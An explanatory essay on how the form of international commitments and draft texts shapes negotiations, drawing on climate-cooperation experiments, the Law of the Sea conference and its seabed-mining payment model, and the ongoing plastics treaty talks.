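### Commitments that nobody enforces

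Few treaties are enforced as reliably as the software enforced commitments in the laboratory. When enforcement was removed, players who made individual pledges promised more (65% of the optimum instead of 40%) but invested less (34% instead of 45%). Anyone who compared only the promises would have wrongly concluded that removing enforcement increased ambition.

The uniform minimum also lost much of its effect, with investment falling from 83% to 52%, still significantly more than the other designs achieved with enforcement. Many people evidently keep a promise at least in part, whereas standard theory predicts that selfish players will invest nothing if they can break their promises without penalty.

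A second experiment was less encouraging. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) tested the lowest-proposal rule on groups of four identical players. It combined the rule with a ratchet, which barred players from lowering their contributions from one period to the next and was modelled on the Paris requirement that each new pledge go beyond the last. The ratchet alone reduced cooperation, because players contributed little at first to avoid locking themselves in. Adding a binding minimum raised cooperation from 24.5% to 49.3% of the way between the selfish outcome and the social optimum. A minimum that players could ignore had no significant effect overall.

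The unenforced minimum seemed to help at first, but the benefit faded as players saw others contribute less than the agreed amount and cut their own contributions in response. In the Munich experiment, players joined a new group every round, so they had less opportunity to retaliate against anyone who had contributed too little. Governments deal with the same partners for decades, so the fixed groups studied by Alt and colleagues are the closer comparison on this point.

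### A carbon price at model United Nations conferences

*A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) tested the carbon price in a more realistic setting. The experiment took place at six one-day conferences at universities in Germany and Switzerland, with 120 student delegates. At each conference, two committees of ten delegates met separately. The delegates represented the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, China, India and Saudi Arabia, and prepared for almost eight hours on average.

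One committee agreed on a non-binding global goal, and each delegation then set its own binding target. The other negotiated a uniform carbon price for 2030, 2040 and 2050 that bound every country that voted for the resolution. To make the results comparable, the organisers told everyone to assume that emissions would rise by 40% at a price of zero, stay level at $60 a tonne and fall by 40% at $120.

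Averaged over the three dates, emissions fell by about 20% in the carbon-price committees and about 5% in the pledge committees. The difference was statistically significant only for 2050. Both kinds of committee let emissions rise by about 8% in 2030, so most of the additional cuts in the carbon-price committees came at the later dates.

The uniform price also won more support, with 93% of delegations voting for the resolution compared with 80% in the pledge committees. Hofmann and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia explained during the talks that, as fossil fuel exporters, they had more to fear from a high carbon price elsewhere than from a moderate one at home, so they offered to support the resolution if the others kept the price down. Without them, the others would probably have chosen a much higher price for 2030, so some of the extra support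 came from agreeing to a lower price.

The uniform price also held back the most willing countries. The European Union, Japan, Canada and Australia promised larger cuts when they set their own targets. Some delegations in the price committees offered to go beyond the agreed minimum, but the experiment did not count these offers.

Delegates for India, South Africa and sometimes China objected to paying the same price as rich countries. They eventually agreed, partly because their countries would suffer badly from climate change and partly because they expected a later conference to create a fund to help them. The organisers had taken compensation off the agenda by announcing that conference in advance. They also told the price committees that governments had already agreed to a uniform price and that a border tax would accompany it. In real talks, governments would have to negotiate all of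 this, which might be harder than choosing the price.

### Experiments on pledge-and-review

Under the Paris design, known as pledge-and-review, governments publish their pledges and others review them. Supporters hope that public scrutiny, and the embarrassment it can cause, will make up for weak pledges.

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had groups of five students choose a collective target, make individual pledges and then contribute to avoiding a simulated catastrophe. In some versions, the players graded one another. Grading affected targets and pledges more than it affected contributions. Contributions rose most, by 19%, when players knew the grades would come at the end, though this difference was of borderline statistical significance. Even then, the average probability of catastrophe was 62%, down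 from 84%.

In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025), groups of three voted on pledges their members proposed. Some groups also had fines for exceeding a pledge, and in others members rated each other's behaviour. None of these arrangements reduced emissions. Most players joined the agreements and kept their pledges, but the pledges required too little of them. Downs and colleagues had warned about real treaties that combine high compliance with shallow requirements. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, also found that pledge-and-review failed to improve cooperation.

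*Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) reports a better result from an experiment in which two players made pledges that took effect only if both approved them. Contributions averaged 5.5 units out of 12, compared with 2.6 in an ordinary game without approval. Much like a uniform minimum, the vote protects a generous player, who can cancel the deal if the partner offers little. The effect on contributions was smaller and statistically unclear when the players would receive different amounts if the deal failed. Governments in the Paris Agreement do not vote on one another's pledges, but they can refuse to join the agreement or withdraw from it.

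Weak pledges may still have an advantage. Bård Harstad, who developed the theory that Lippert and Tremewan tested, predicts that countries will make smaller cuts under pledge-and-review than if they bargained over everyone's cuts together, but that more countries will join because they have to do less.

Letting governments commit in smaller steps may also help. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, let some players contribute in five instalments per round instead of all at once. A player could put in a little, see whether the others did the same and then add more. Average contributions nearly doubled, from 31.5 to 59.5 units out of 100. This suggests including shorter intervals between pledges as an option in climate menus.

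### How far the results carry over

The experiments give good evidence that the kind of commitment can change the outcome when the players and their interests stay the same, but much weaker evidence about how large the effect would be among governments. None of the papers that the economics database IDEAS lists as citing Schmidt and Ockenfels is a direct replication. Del Ponte and colleagues point out that the Munich experiment had no group without commitments, so it shows that a uniform minimum does better than individual pledges, but not whether individual pledges do better than no commitments.

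The Munich instructions may have exaggerated the advantage of the uniform minimum. Players under that rule read that they could raise their proposals to 75 or 80 "without risk", with an explanation of why. Delegations would have to work this out themselves and then trust the enforcement enough to act on it. In the experiment by Alt and colleagues, average cooperation under the binding minimum never exceeded 65% of the optimum.

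A uniform rule can also look unfair. If all four players in Munich invest 75, A gives up 37.5% of A's starting money and D gives up 94%. D still gains more than A, because the poorer players, C and D, receive the highest returns. If D's return had been 0.2, a uniform minimum would have cost D more than it brought in, and D would have proposed zero. Many developing countries expect to benefit greatly from slower warming, but they also argue that rich countries caused most of the warming and should pay more. Experienced negotiators may insist on this more than students do, since the leaders LeVeck and colleagues recruited were unusually willing to reject low offers.

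The players also had no voters or legislatures to answer to. A government may favour a carbon price in negotiations and then lose an election over fuel costs. A national pledge is easier to defend at home because the government can choose the policies its supporters dislike least. Schmidt and Ockenfels caution against concluding that changing the form of negotiation would automatically increase real-world cooperation.

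### Which technologies offer a single number

A uniform commitment needs a quantity that governments can measure and compare across countries, and the same figure should require a similar kind of effort from each. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest minimum corporate taxes and maximum tariffs as further candidates. For contributions to a climate fund, they think a common formula, such as a share of national income, might work better than a common amount. Technology treaties vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

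| Subject | Possible common number | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Percentage cut from a base year | Which chemicals to cover, and extra time for poorer countries |
| Carbon dioxide | Minimum price per tonne | Existing fuel taxes and subsidies, and compensation |
| Nuclear missiles | Number of launchers or warheads | Accuracy, range and new types of weapon |
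| Plastics | Tonnes of new plastic produced | Harmful additives, product design and waste |
| Autonomous weapons | None that is obvious | How much control a person must have over an attack |

The ozone talks are the closest real example of a uniform commitment. The rival proposals for an aerosol ban and a production cap were hard to compare, but a percentage cut gave governments one figure to bargain over. The Montreal Protocol applied that figure equally to all industrial countries and addressed fairness by letting developing countries comply later. This fits the experimental results, but far fewer companies made CFCs than burn fossil fuels, so the protocol might also have succeeded with another kind of commitment.

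A ban is also a uniform commitment, with the limit set at zero. It is simple to state, but it burdens a country that relies on the banned technology much more than one that has never used it. Governments could agree to ban a defined class of autonomous weapons, but they would first have to settle a dispute over how to word the definition.

Limits on the computing power used to train AI models would also give negotiators a number. With any such figure, governments may limit what is easy to count while expanding things that are harder to count. After the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972, both put more warheads on each missile.

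## Law of the sea: replacing alternatives with a single text

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, negotiated a treaty on every use of the ocean. Its agenda had 25 items, including fishing, shipping, pollution and mining. Many governments would accept a rule on one subject only in return for a rule on another, and they submitted far more proposals than delegates could compare. In 1975 the conference asked the chairs of its three committees to replace the rival proposals with a single text, and every later draft was based on that text.

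### A conference without a draft

At the UN's first law of the sea conference, in 1958, governments worked from a complete draft by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The third conference had no such draft. According to a lecture outline by its last president, the Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh, governments gave the preparations to a committee of 91 states, and the conference began "without the benefit of a single preparatory document" (Koh, in *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*). The committee had published volumes of proposals, but governments had agreed on few of them.

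The conference also made voting difficult. Under a "gentlemen's agreement" of November 1973, delegates would not vote on matters of substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. The conference could decide that those efforts were exhausted only with the support of two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the states at the session, according to the United Nations (2014).

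At Caracas in 1974, the committee responsible for coastal waters, straits and the high seas condensed its proposals into a paper called "Main trends". Stevenson and Oxman (1975), both members of the American delegation, write in *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* that the paper set out "a clear and limited number of alternatives on virtually every issue". They credit it with making orderly negotiation possible. But delegates settled little when they went through it again in Geneva the following spring.

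On 15 April 1975 the conference president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, proposed that each committee chair prepare a single text. Several governments had doubts, according to the record of the United Nations' *11th Meeting of the General Committee* (1975). Peru's delegate argued that under the rules only delegations could write such a text. China's delegate thought it was too early because states had not seriously discussed the main questions. Poland's delegate wanted the working groups to finish first. Iceland's delegate replied that neither consensus nor a majority was possible, so a chair's text was the only realistic way forward. Three days later the conference agreed. Lake, in *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*, calls the decision an "expedient" that let delegates go home with a draft after six weeks of deadlock.

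A single text could have come sooner. Andrés Aguilar of Venezuela had written one for the same committee at Caracas, but others persuaded him not to introduce it (Miles (1977), *The structure and effects of the decision process in the Seabed Committee*). The text the committee issued in 1975 was reportedly not strikingly different from his. The extra months of debate over alternatives may therefore have changed the substance very little, though they probably made delegates more willing to let a chair choose.

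### The burden of objection

The chairs distributed their texts on the last day of the Geneva session, so nobody had time to debate them. Amerasinghe's covering note to the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975) described it as a "procedural device" that bound no one. Any delegation could still propose amendments.

The single text made some outcomes much easier to reach than others. As long as "Main trends" was the working paper, a government could keep its preferred formula under consideration without doing anything. Once the chair had picked one formula, a government that disliked it had to write an amendment, find supporters and convince the chair that enough states wanted the change, while supporters of the chair's wording could simply wait. Krueger, Knight and colleagues, private citizens who advised the American government, noticed this within a year. In *The Third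 United Nations Law of the Sea Conference* (1976), they warned that single drafts carry "almost a presumption of agreement unless strong objections are voiced". They thought the substance would become harder to change the longer the text remained in use, because delegates would turn to fine points of drafting.

Later decisions strengthened the presumption. In August 1976 some delegations wanted to revise the whole text on coastal waters and the high seas again, article by article, but the committee chose to concentrate on a few disputed questions (Aguilar, 1976, *Report by Mr. Andres Aguilar M., Chairman of the Second Committee*). In 1977 the conference told the chairs to change the wording only where negotiations had taken place or where changes elsewhere in the text required it, so articles that nobody had managed to reopen stayed largely as the chairs had written them.

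| Text | Date | Who decided what went in |
|---|---|---|
| "Main trends" | 1974 | Delegations proposed the formulas and committee officers arranged them |
| Single negotiating text | May 1975 | Each committee chair |
| Revised single text | May 1976 | Each committee chair, after further discussion |
| Composite text | July 1977 | Each chair for that committee's subjects, with suggestions from the president |
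| Later revisions | 1979–1981 | The president and chairs together, if a change had broad support |
| Convention | April 1982 | The conference, by vote |

The chairs had considerable power, though not the monopoly over proposals that school officials have in Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter model. The political scientist Jonas Tallberg offers an explanation of why governments accept this. Large negotiations tend to break down because the agenda becomes too crowded, or because governments hide how far they would go and so miss a deal that all would accept. His *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006) lists single negotiating texts among the remedies for crowded agendas. A chair also hears in private what each government would accept, and controls the procedure. Tallberg expects chairs to use these advantages both to reach an agreement and to move it towards the outcome they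 prefer.

Aguilar's report illustrates his control over procedure. In 1976 he personally chose the members of the small groups that tried to settle the hardest questions. He tried to balance opposing interests and regions, and included delegations he thought could help find a compromise. He refused to propose his own compromise wording, partly because delegates might have mistaken it for a new official text, but he had already indicated possible solutions in his introduction to the revised draft.

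President Jimmy Carter used a single text with only two parties at Camp David in September 1978. *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury's negotiation manual, describes the talks. American mediators wrote a draft agreement between Egypt and Israel and asked each side to criticise it rather than accept it. They revised it about 23 times in 13 days before Carter asked both leaders for a yes or no. With this method, neither side had to make concessions directly to the other. Carter knew whose consent he needed, could test new wording within hours and had American aid to offer, whereas the Geneva chairs had less than three weeks to write for about 140 states.

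### The 200-mile zone

The method worked best on a question where governments already nearly agreed. Kenya proposed an economic zone for coastal states in 1972, and Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela proposed a similar "patrimonial sea" in 1973. Within 200 nautical miles of its shore, a coastal state would control fish, oil and minerals, while other countries' ships and aircraft could still pass through.

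In Geneva, legal experts from some 40 countries met almost daily under Jens Evensen of Norway and drafted articles on the exclusive economic zone. Reynaldo Galindo Pohl of El Salvador, who chaired the committee that year, drew on their work for the 1975 text. Stevenson and Oxman thought this text reflected a real basis for agreement. The 200-mile limit remained in every later draft.

Governments continued to argue about the zone's legal status. If it was part of the high seas, any use the treaty didn't mention would remain open to everyone. If it resembled territorial waters, such uses would belong to the coastal state. This mattered to navies, for example, which wanted to hold exercises there. Aguilar set up a small group on the question in 1976. It concentrated on wording that equated the zone with neither the high seas nor territorial waters. The group met seven times without a practical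 result, though Aguilar thought it was very close to one.

Negotiators led by Jorge Castañeda of Mexico developed that idea in 1977. The convention gives the zone a "specific legal regime", and if states dispute a right that the treaty does not assign, they must settle the dispute on the basis of equity. With only one text to amend, delegates could concentrate on the few articles where this problem arose and leave the limit and the resource rights alone.

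### Whether coastal states captured the text

Miles argued in 1977 that this apparent success came at the expense of other countries. He wrote that coastal states had "effectively captured" the Group of 77, the coalition of developing countries, which by then had more than 100 members. He thought the revised text of 1976 failed landlocked states, states with short or crowded coastlines, countries whose fleets fished far from home, and, on scientific research, the leading maritime states.

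The chairs' backgrounds give the criticism some support. Aguilar represented Venezuela, a sponsor of the patrimonial sea, and had written a paper on it. Galindo Pohl also came from a Latin American coastal state. Before the chairs began writing, a Bolivian delegate had complained that "Main trends" neglected landlocked countries' access to the sea and their share in the economic zones. The landlocked countries' difficulties therefore began before the single text replaced the alternatives, but the single text made those difficulties harder to correct.

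The zone also succeeded for the simpler reason that most governments at the conference, including the United States, had long coastlines and stood to gain from it. Krueger and colleagues considered this part of the 1975 text essentially an acceptable agreement for their country. Even a chair from a landlocked state would have struggled to write anything very different. The final convention gave landlocked states transit to the sea and some access to their neighbours' surplus fish, but let each coastal state decide how large its surplus was.

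Miles also predicted that the conference would probably fail, mainly because it was trying to settle the entire law of the sea at once. That prediction was wrong, but his argument about who gained from the text does not depend on it.

### Deep-seabed mining

The dispute over mining concerned manganese nodules, mineral lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Most lie more than 3,600 metres deep. In 1970 the UN General Assembly had declared that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction was "the common heritage of mankind". Developing countries wanted a new International Seabed Authority to do the mining or control it directly, while industrial countries wanted guaranteed access for their companies.

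At Caracas the Group of 77 had proposed that all mining "be conducted directly by the Authority", which could bring in companies "if it considers it appropriate". In Geneva, Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka, who chaired the working group on mining, looked for a compromise. The United States suggested that each applicant submit two sites of equal size. The Authority would reserve one and could negotiate the best terms available for it, while the treaty would fix the conditions for the other. The Soviet Union proposed separate areas for mining by states and by the Authority. Pinto put a version of this parallel system in his personal draft of the mining conditions, but took it out after the Group of 77 rejected it.

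Paul Engo of Cameroon, the committee's chair, was responsible for the final wording of the seabed text. According to Krueger and colleagues, he rewrote Pinto's draft extensively and moved it towards the Group of 77. His Article 22 repeated phrases the group had used at Caracas. Matching words are usually weak evidence of influence, but here observers also knew who had changed the draft. Stevenson and Oxman add that Pinto had reached a more balanced version through private consultations but finished it after the deadline. Delegates received copies of that version, but the official text did not include it.

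The two versions divided control of the Authority very differently. Engo's text created a council of 36 members, with six seats for countries that had invested heavily in mining, had the technology or were major importers of the minerals. Important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes plus one. Pinto's version had nine seats for the leading industrial countries and required three-quarters of the votes. If both councils had 36 members and everyone voted, blocking a decision would take 12 votes under Engo's rule and 10 under Pinto's. The six countries in Engo's text would therefore need six allies, while the nine in Pinto's would need only one.

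The 1976 revision moved back towards the industrial countries' position and gave companies access to sites, as well as the Authority's own mining company, the Enterprise. Many developing countries objected. Evensen led informal talks on a compromise in 1977, but Engo changed parts of the outcome before it went into the composite text. The United Nations' *Memorandum by the President of the Conference on document A/CONF.62/WP.10* (1977) made clear that Engo alone was responsible for the seabed provisions, because each chair had the final say on their own subjects. Elliot Richardson, the chief American negotiator, called the result fundamentally unacceptable.

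In 1978 governments took back some of this power. They agreed that no chair or president could change the text alone unless the full conference had shown widespread support for the change and it would substantially improve the prospects of consensus. They also set up negotiating groups on the hardest issues, including one under Koh on the payments miners would owe. In *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, a study of climate talks, Walker and Biedenkopf (2020) find that negotiators let a chair mediate on substance when they believe the chair is competent and acts in everyone's interest. This helps explain why governments treated the chairs differently, since Engo had lost that confidence among industrial countries, while Koh won support from both sides.

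### What the MIT model computed

Koh's group had to decide how, when and how much miners would pay the Authority. The two main options were a royalty on production, which miners would owe whether or not they made money, and a share of their profits. A royalty would give the Authority early and fairly predictable income. Companies preferred to share profits because they would pay most when they could best afford it. Socialist countries, whose economies did not use the concept of profit, preferred a simple royalty.

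Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under J. Daniel Nyhart had built a computer model of a mining project that could compare such terms. Doelling (1978), in *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining*, explains how it worked:

1. A user entered almost 200 assumptions, including the depth of the site, the distance to port and the metal content of the nodules.
2. The model worked out the equipment needed, such as pumps, pipes and transport ships, and estimated what it would cost to buy and run.
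3. It scheduled costs, sales and taxes by year to give the project's cash flow.
4. From the cash flow it calculated the internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which the project's future income is worth exactly as much as its costs.

The standard case was a project that collected three million tons of nodules a year. It spent about $560 million before earning anything, then had annual revenue of $258 million and running costs of about $100 million. Its rate of return was 18.1%.

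| Change from the standard case | Rate of return |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1% |
| Revenue 25% higher | 24.5% |
| Revenue 25% lower | 9.5% |
| Capital costs 25% higher | 15.0% |
| No borrowed money | 15.4% |
| Two-year delay between investment and production | 13.0% |

Investors could then earn about 10% risk-free on US Treasury bills, as a participant pointed out in a panel discussion printed with Pal (1979), *Financial Arrangements*. A project that lost a quarter of its expected revenue would therefore have done slightly worse than Treasury bills.

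The same figures show how the form of payment affects who bears the risk. In the standard case, a 10% royalty and a 16% share of the surplus after running costs would each bring the Authority about $26 million a year. If revenue fell by half, the surplus would shrink to $29 million, of which the royalty would take $13 million and the 16% share less than $5 million.

### How delegates used the model

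Mati Pal, the UN economist who was secretary of Koh's group, doubted that any calculation could settle the dispute. A model can estimate a company's return under given terms, but it cannot determine what return is fair. Mining companies and developing countries also judged the risks differently. Developing countries expected an international authority to be a more dependable partner than an unstable government, while the companies saw a new institution that nobody had dealt with. According to Pal, Koh thought the group should stop arguing over supposedly objective answers and strike a political bargain.

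The model nevertheless helped with the bargaining. The best-known example is in *Getting to Yes*, summarised in LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*. India had proposed an initial fee, which Fisher and Ury put at $60 million per site, and the United States wanted none. The model's results led both to reconsider. By Doelling's figures, the standard project was worth $36 million more than it cost, at a discount rate of 16% and before any payment to the Authority. An initial fee of $60 million would have turned this gain into a loss, but a much smaller fee would not. The results therefore contradicted both India's assumption that companies could easily pay the fee and the American position that they could pay nothing in advance.

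James Sebenius, a member of the American delegation who later taught at Harvard, compared this case with three other negotiations. In *The computer as mediator* (1982), he argues that a model can act as a mediator if it appears independent and credible. Delegates can test proposals on it without committing themselves. They can also change their positions because the analysis has convinced them, which is easier than conceding to an opponent. The MIT team had developed more than three-quarters of its cost estimates independently of the mining consortia, though company representatives reviewed earlier drafts.

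The convention let each miner choose between two payment systems. Both required an application fee of $500,000 and an annual fee of $1 million until production began.

| System | Early production | Later production |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty only | 5% of the metals' value | 12% |
| Mixed: royalty | 2% of the metals' value | 4% |
| Mixed: share of profits that represent a return below 10% | 35% | 40% |
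| Mixed: share of profits that represent a return of 10–20% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Mixed: share of profits that represent a return above 20% | 50% | 70% |

The royalty-only rate rose after ten years. In the mixed system, the higher rates began once a miner had recovered its development costs with interest. The profit shares applied only to profits from the mining itself, because industrial countries did not want the Authority to tax refineries on their territory.

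These rising shares could appeal to both sides because the two sides expected different profits. Developing countries that expected mining to be very profitable could anticipate receiving up to 70% of the highest profits, while companies that feared poor results would owe much less if profits were low. This is an example of what Sebenius calls dovetailing differences.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the model. The 1977 composite text already combined a fee, a royalty and a share of profits, but left out the figures. Mining companies had brought rates of return into the discussion themselves. By the time Pal spoke, negotiators had also accepted that early payments should be small. The model therefore probably influenced the rates, and delegates' willingness to accept them, more than the basic structure. Sebenius himself warns that models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic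 values clash. The American government soon rejected the whole mining system, including the financial terms that its negotiators had helped design.

### The American refusal and the 1994 agreement

By 1980 Richardson expected the United States to be able to sign the treaty. Ronald Reagan took office the next January and ordered a review, which found the mining rules unacceptable. The administration objected to limits on seabed production, compulsory transfers of technology, the distribution of votes in the Authority and a review clause under which later amendments could bind a state that had not ratified them. In the final weeks, industrial countries proposed that such amendments take effect only if every party ratified them, but the conference did not accept this. On 30 April 1982 it adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with the United States among the four against and 17 countries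 abstaining.

This case tests the earlier prediction that a single draft would produce a treaty stronger than the weakest alternative if reluctant states could not easily bring that alternative back. The draft did produce a stronger treaty, but the United States was prepared to stay outside it, and no voting rule could compel it to join. In the terms of the five-state example, the chairs had proposed more than State 2 would accept. The change of US president complicates this judgement, because a text that was probably acceptable to the United States in 1980 was unacceptable a year later, so better drafting might not have helped.

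By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force a year later, but almost all came from developing countries. States and companies had meanwhile been competing for mine sites under the convention and outside it (Broadus and Hoagland, *Conflict Resolution*, 1984). Governments therefore negotiated an agreement in July 1994 that removed the production limits and compulsory technology transfers and guaranteed the United States a council seat if it joined. Germany, Italy, France, Japan, China, Russia and Britain all became parties to the convention within about three years. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

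The mining rules thus became less demanding, and participation rose. It is hard to say whether these changes made the rules more or less ambitious overall, since no commercial mining had begun by the end of 2025. The 1994 agreement also cancelled the detailed payment rates, so no company ever paid them.

The rest of the convention had more effect. The convention has about 170 parties, allows almost no reservations, and requires states to submit many kinds of dispute to a court or arbitrators. The United States proclaimed its own 200-mile zone in 1983 and treats most of the non-mining provisions as customary law. But the zone may be a poor measure of the convention's depth, because many coastal states were already extending their fishing limits to 200 miles and would probably have continued without a treaty. The convention required more of them where it limited their claims. It capped territorial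 waters at 12 miles and required countries that had claimed full sovereignty over 200 miles to let foreign ships and aircraft through most of that area.

We cannot know whether a draft with alternatives would have led to a better result. The single text preserved an agreement on the economic zone that delegates had largely worked out themselves, but on mining it let one chair choose between positions that were still far apart, and the choice moved back and forth from one version to the next. This suggests that a single text works best when it follows serious negotiation, as Poland's delegate had argued in 1975.

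### Payment options for the mining code

The 1994 agreement left the Authority to devise new payment terms in its mining code, the regulations for commercial extraction. The Authority again turned to MIT, whose *Development of an Economic Model* screens a range of payment systems, including some that combine different kinds of payment, and examines a shortlist in detail. For each system, the model estimates what the Authority would receive over time, the returns for nodule collectors and metal processors, and each side's share of net revenue.

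Other groups built models too, and in 2018 the Council of the International Seabed Authority commissioned a comparison of four of them. The comparison deliberately left open which was right. According to DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019), the models differed over how quickly a mine would reach full production, what the metals would be worth, how much refining would cost and whether to count manganese. These unknowns affected the results far more than small changes in the royalty rate. The first MIT model had shown a similar sensitivity in 1978, when reducing revenue by a quarter cut the rate of return by about half.

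The Council ended its July 2025 session without adopting the code, and negotiations continued into 2026. Many governments want a pause on mining until the rules can protect marine life. Companies may also have a way around the Authority. Groves (2012) argued in *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* that American companies could rely on domestic law and agreements with other countries. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 American mining law, and a US subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company applied for one within days.

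## Plastics and Paris: drafts that keep rival options side by side

Governments at the law of the sea conference dropped rival wordings after two years and let chairs write a single draft. Most environmental talks keep rival wordings for much longer. Plastics negotiators have worked from drafts containing rival options since 2023 and still have no treaty. Climate negotiators began 2015 with an 86-page text full of competing proposals and adopted the Paris Agreement that December.

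Countries in the plastics talks disagree most about whether to limit production of primary plastic polymers, the new raw plastic made mostly from oil and gas. The UN Environment Assembly's 2022 resolution launching the talks called for a treaty covering "the full life cycle of plastic". Supporters of a limit think this obviously includes production. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran and other oil producers reply that the treaty is meant to end plastic pollution, not plastic.

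### From an options paper to a 70-page draft

The secretariat drew on 67 submissions from governments and groups of governments for its April 2023 options paper, and received another 176 from companies, campaigners and other outsiders. The paper, UNEP's *Potential options for elements towards an international legally binding instrument* (2023), sorts the options into 12 possible obligations, starting with production. Where the secretariat saw gaps, it added options and marked them in footnotes. The production options ranged from a moratorium on new plastic, through global reduction targets, to targets that each country would choose for itself. The list also included licences, taxes and reporting rules. The paper offered no treaty wording, so delegates could discuss the ideas before negotiating the text.

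At their second session, in Paris, governments asked the chair, Gustavo Meza-Cuadra of Peru, for a zero draft that could show the full range of views through options. The draft came out in September. It had 13 control measures, eight of them with two options and two with three. Production was one of those with three:

1. Each country would have to keep its production within a common reduction target.
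2. Countries would share a global reduction target and set national targets to meet it.
3. Each country would have to manage and reduce production, but would decide for itself by how much.

The moratorium was gone and the annex meant to hold the targets was blank, but all three options obliged countries to act. The chair explained in a note printed with UNEP's *Zero draft text of the international legally binding instrument on plastic pollution* (2023) that the draft had no specific options for members who wanted to leave out a type of measure. A government opposed to any rule on production therefore had no option in the article that it could support.

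Such governments got their chance in Nairobi that November, where delegates spent most of the session proposing new wording. The committee then told the secretariat to merge everything without changing the substance. The result, UNEP's *Revised draft text of the international legally binding instrument* (2023), ran to about 70 pages, more than twice the length of the zero draft. For example, one version of the treaty's objective was a plain 23-word sentence in the zero draft but had nine sets of brackets in the revised draft, around phrases such as "by 2040" and "from its adverse effects".

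The most important addition, and the shortest, was an option to remove a provision entirely. According to IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, each of the 13 provisions now came with this "no text" option. The zero draft had allowed 2⁸ × 3², or 2,304, combinations of one option per measure. Adding only "no text" to all 13 raises that to 839,808. The new option also gave opponents of a production limit an official alternative that took no work to draft.

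In Ottawa in April 2024, Rwanda and Peru made the most specific proposal of the talks so far, a 40% cut in production by 2040 from a 2025 baseline (Down To Earth, *Ahead of G7 summit in Italy, France flags unsustainable levels*). Down To Earth's *CSE-DTE at Ottawa* reports that some other states wanted certain text omitted but also proposed insertions that would weaken it. This makes sense as a hedge in case the text survives, and it also uses up time. Before the next session, governments set up further work on finance, products and chemicals, but none on production.

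### The chair's texts in Busan and Geneva

Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, who had taken over as chair, tried to shorten the text himself. In October 2024 he circulated a non-paper, an informal text with no official standing. The committee had not asked for one, as Harrington (2025) points out in *The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee Chair's Non-Paper Comparisons*. Vayas suggested wording for most articles but not for the one on production. For that article, he proposed only that governments agree on a process to fill gaps in information about production levels, according to Resource Recycling (2024).

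After a long argument, delegates in Busan that November accepted the non-paper as a starting point. Russia wanted assurances that the 68-page compilation from Ottawa would have equal status and that governments could still choose to have no article on production. Equal status for the compilation also helped Russia's opponents. Rwanda, speaking for 45 African countries, proposed a global target to reduce production to sustainable levels, with a review every five years. Vayas put a production article into his next version and kept it in the "Chair's Text" of 1 December. The options were for the treaty's members to adopt a global target at their first meeting or to have no article.

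Kantai, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) report in *Summary of the First Session of the Fifth Session* that the Chair's Text was only 22 pages long. Vayas had also dropped an article on scope, which one delegation had wanted to use to exclude raw polymers from the treaty. But the cuts were provisional, because the whole text remained in brackets and delegates agreed to use it only on the understanding that anyone could add, delete or change anything. A government that disliked the chair's wording only had to object in Busan, whereas at the law of the sea conference it had to win support for an amendment.

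By then, supporters of a limit had softened their demand. In the closing session Rwanda spoke for 85 countries, which insisted on a global target but left its size to be decided later. Seven months earlier Rwanda had asked for a 40% cut by 2040. Opponents made no comparable concession in public. Iran called the subject "beyond our given mandate", and Oman wanted the article deleted.

When talks resumed in Geneva in August 2025, the text grew again. Within a week it was about 35 pages long and had almost 1,500 brackets, some of them in article titles. An official leading a drafting group called it a "Christmas tree". On 13 August, with two days left, Vayas closed the drafting groups and issued a new text with no articles on production or scope. India considered it a "good enough" starting point. More than 80 countries rejected it, according to Down To Earth's *INC 5.2* (2025).

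The most productive discussion came on the last full day, when about 15 countries met in a small group led by Chile and Japan to work out a package on production, finance, plastic products and decision-making. Vayas issued a revised text shortly before 1 a.m. on 15 August. It described current levels of production as unsustainable but did not limit them. Japan complained that the text did not reflect the small group's results, and Nigeria said it went too far on production. A few hours later Vayas adjourned the session. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 5th Session of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (2025) counts four versions of the treaty in circulation at that point, with no agreement on which to use next.

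### The position at the end of 2026

*Traité plastique* (Jennifer D., 2026) reports that governments elected Julio Cordano of Chile as chair in February 2026. He held informal meetings with heads of delegation and in August published an "aid to negotiations", a set of possible articles based on what they had told him. Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns* reports that the first version left out data on production and consumption. Without such data, it would be hard to tell whether the treaty was reducing the amount of plastic entering the economy.

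A revised version followed in late November, with an article on scope. Under that article, as quoted in Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*, the treaty would not apply to "[levels of] production of [monomers and] plastic polymers in primary forms". If delegates keep "levels of", the treaty could not limit how much plastic countries make but might still cover other aspects of production, such as reporting. If they delete those words, it could not cover the production of raw plastic at all.

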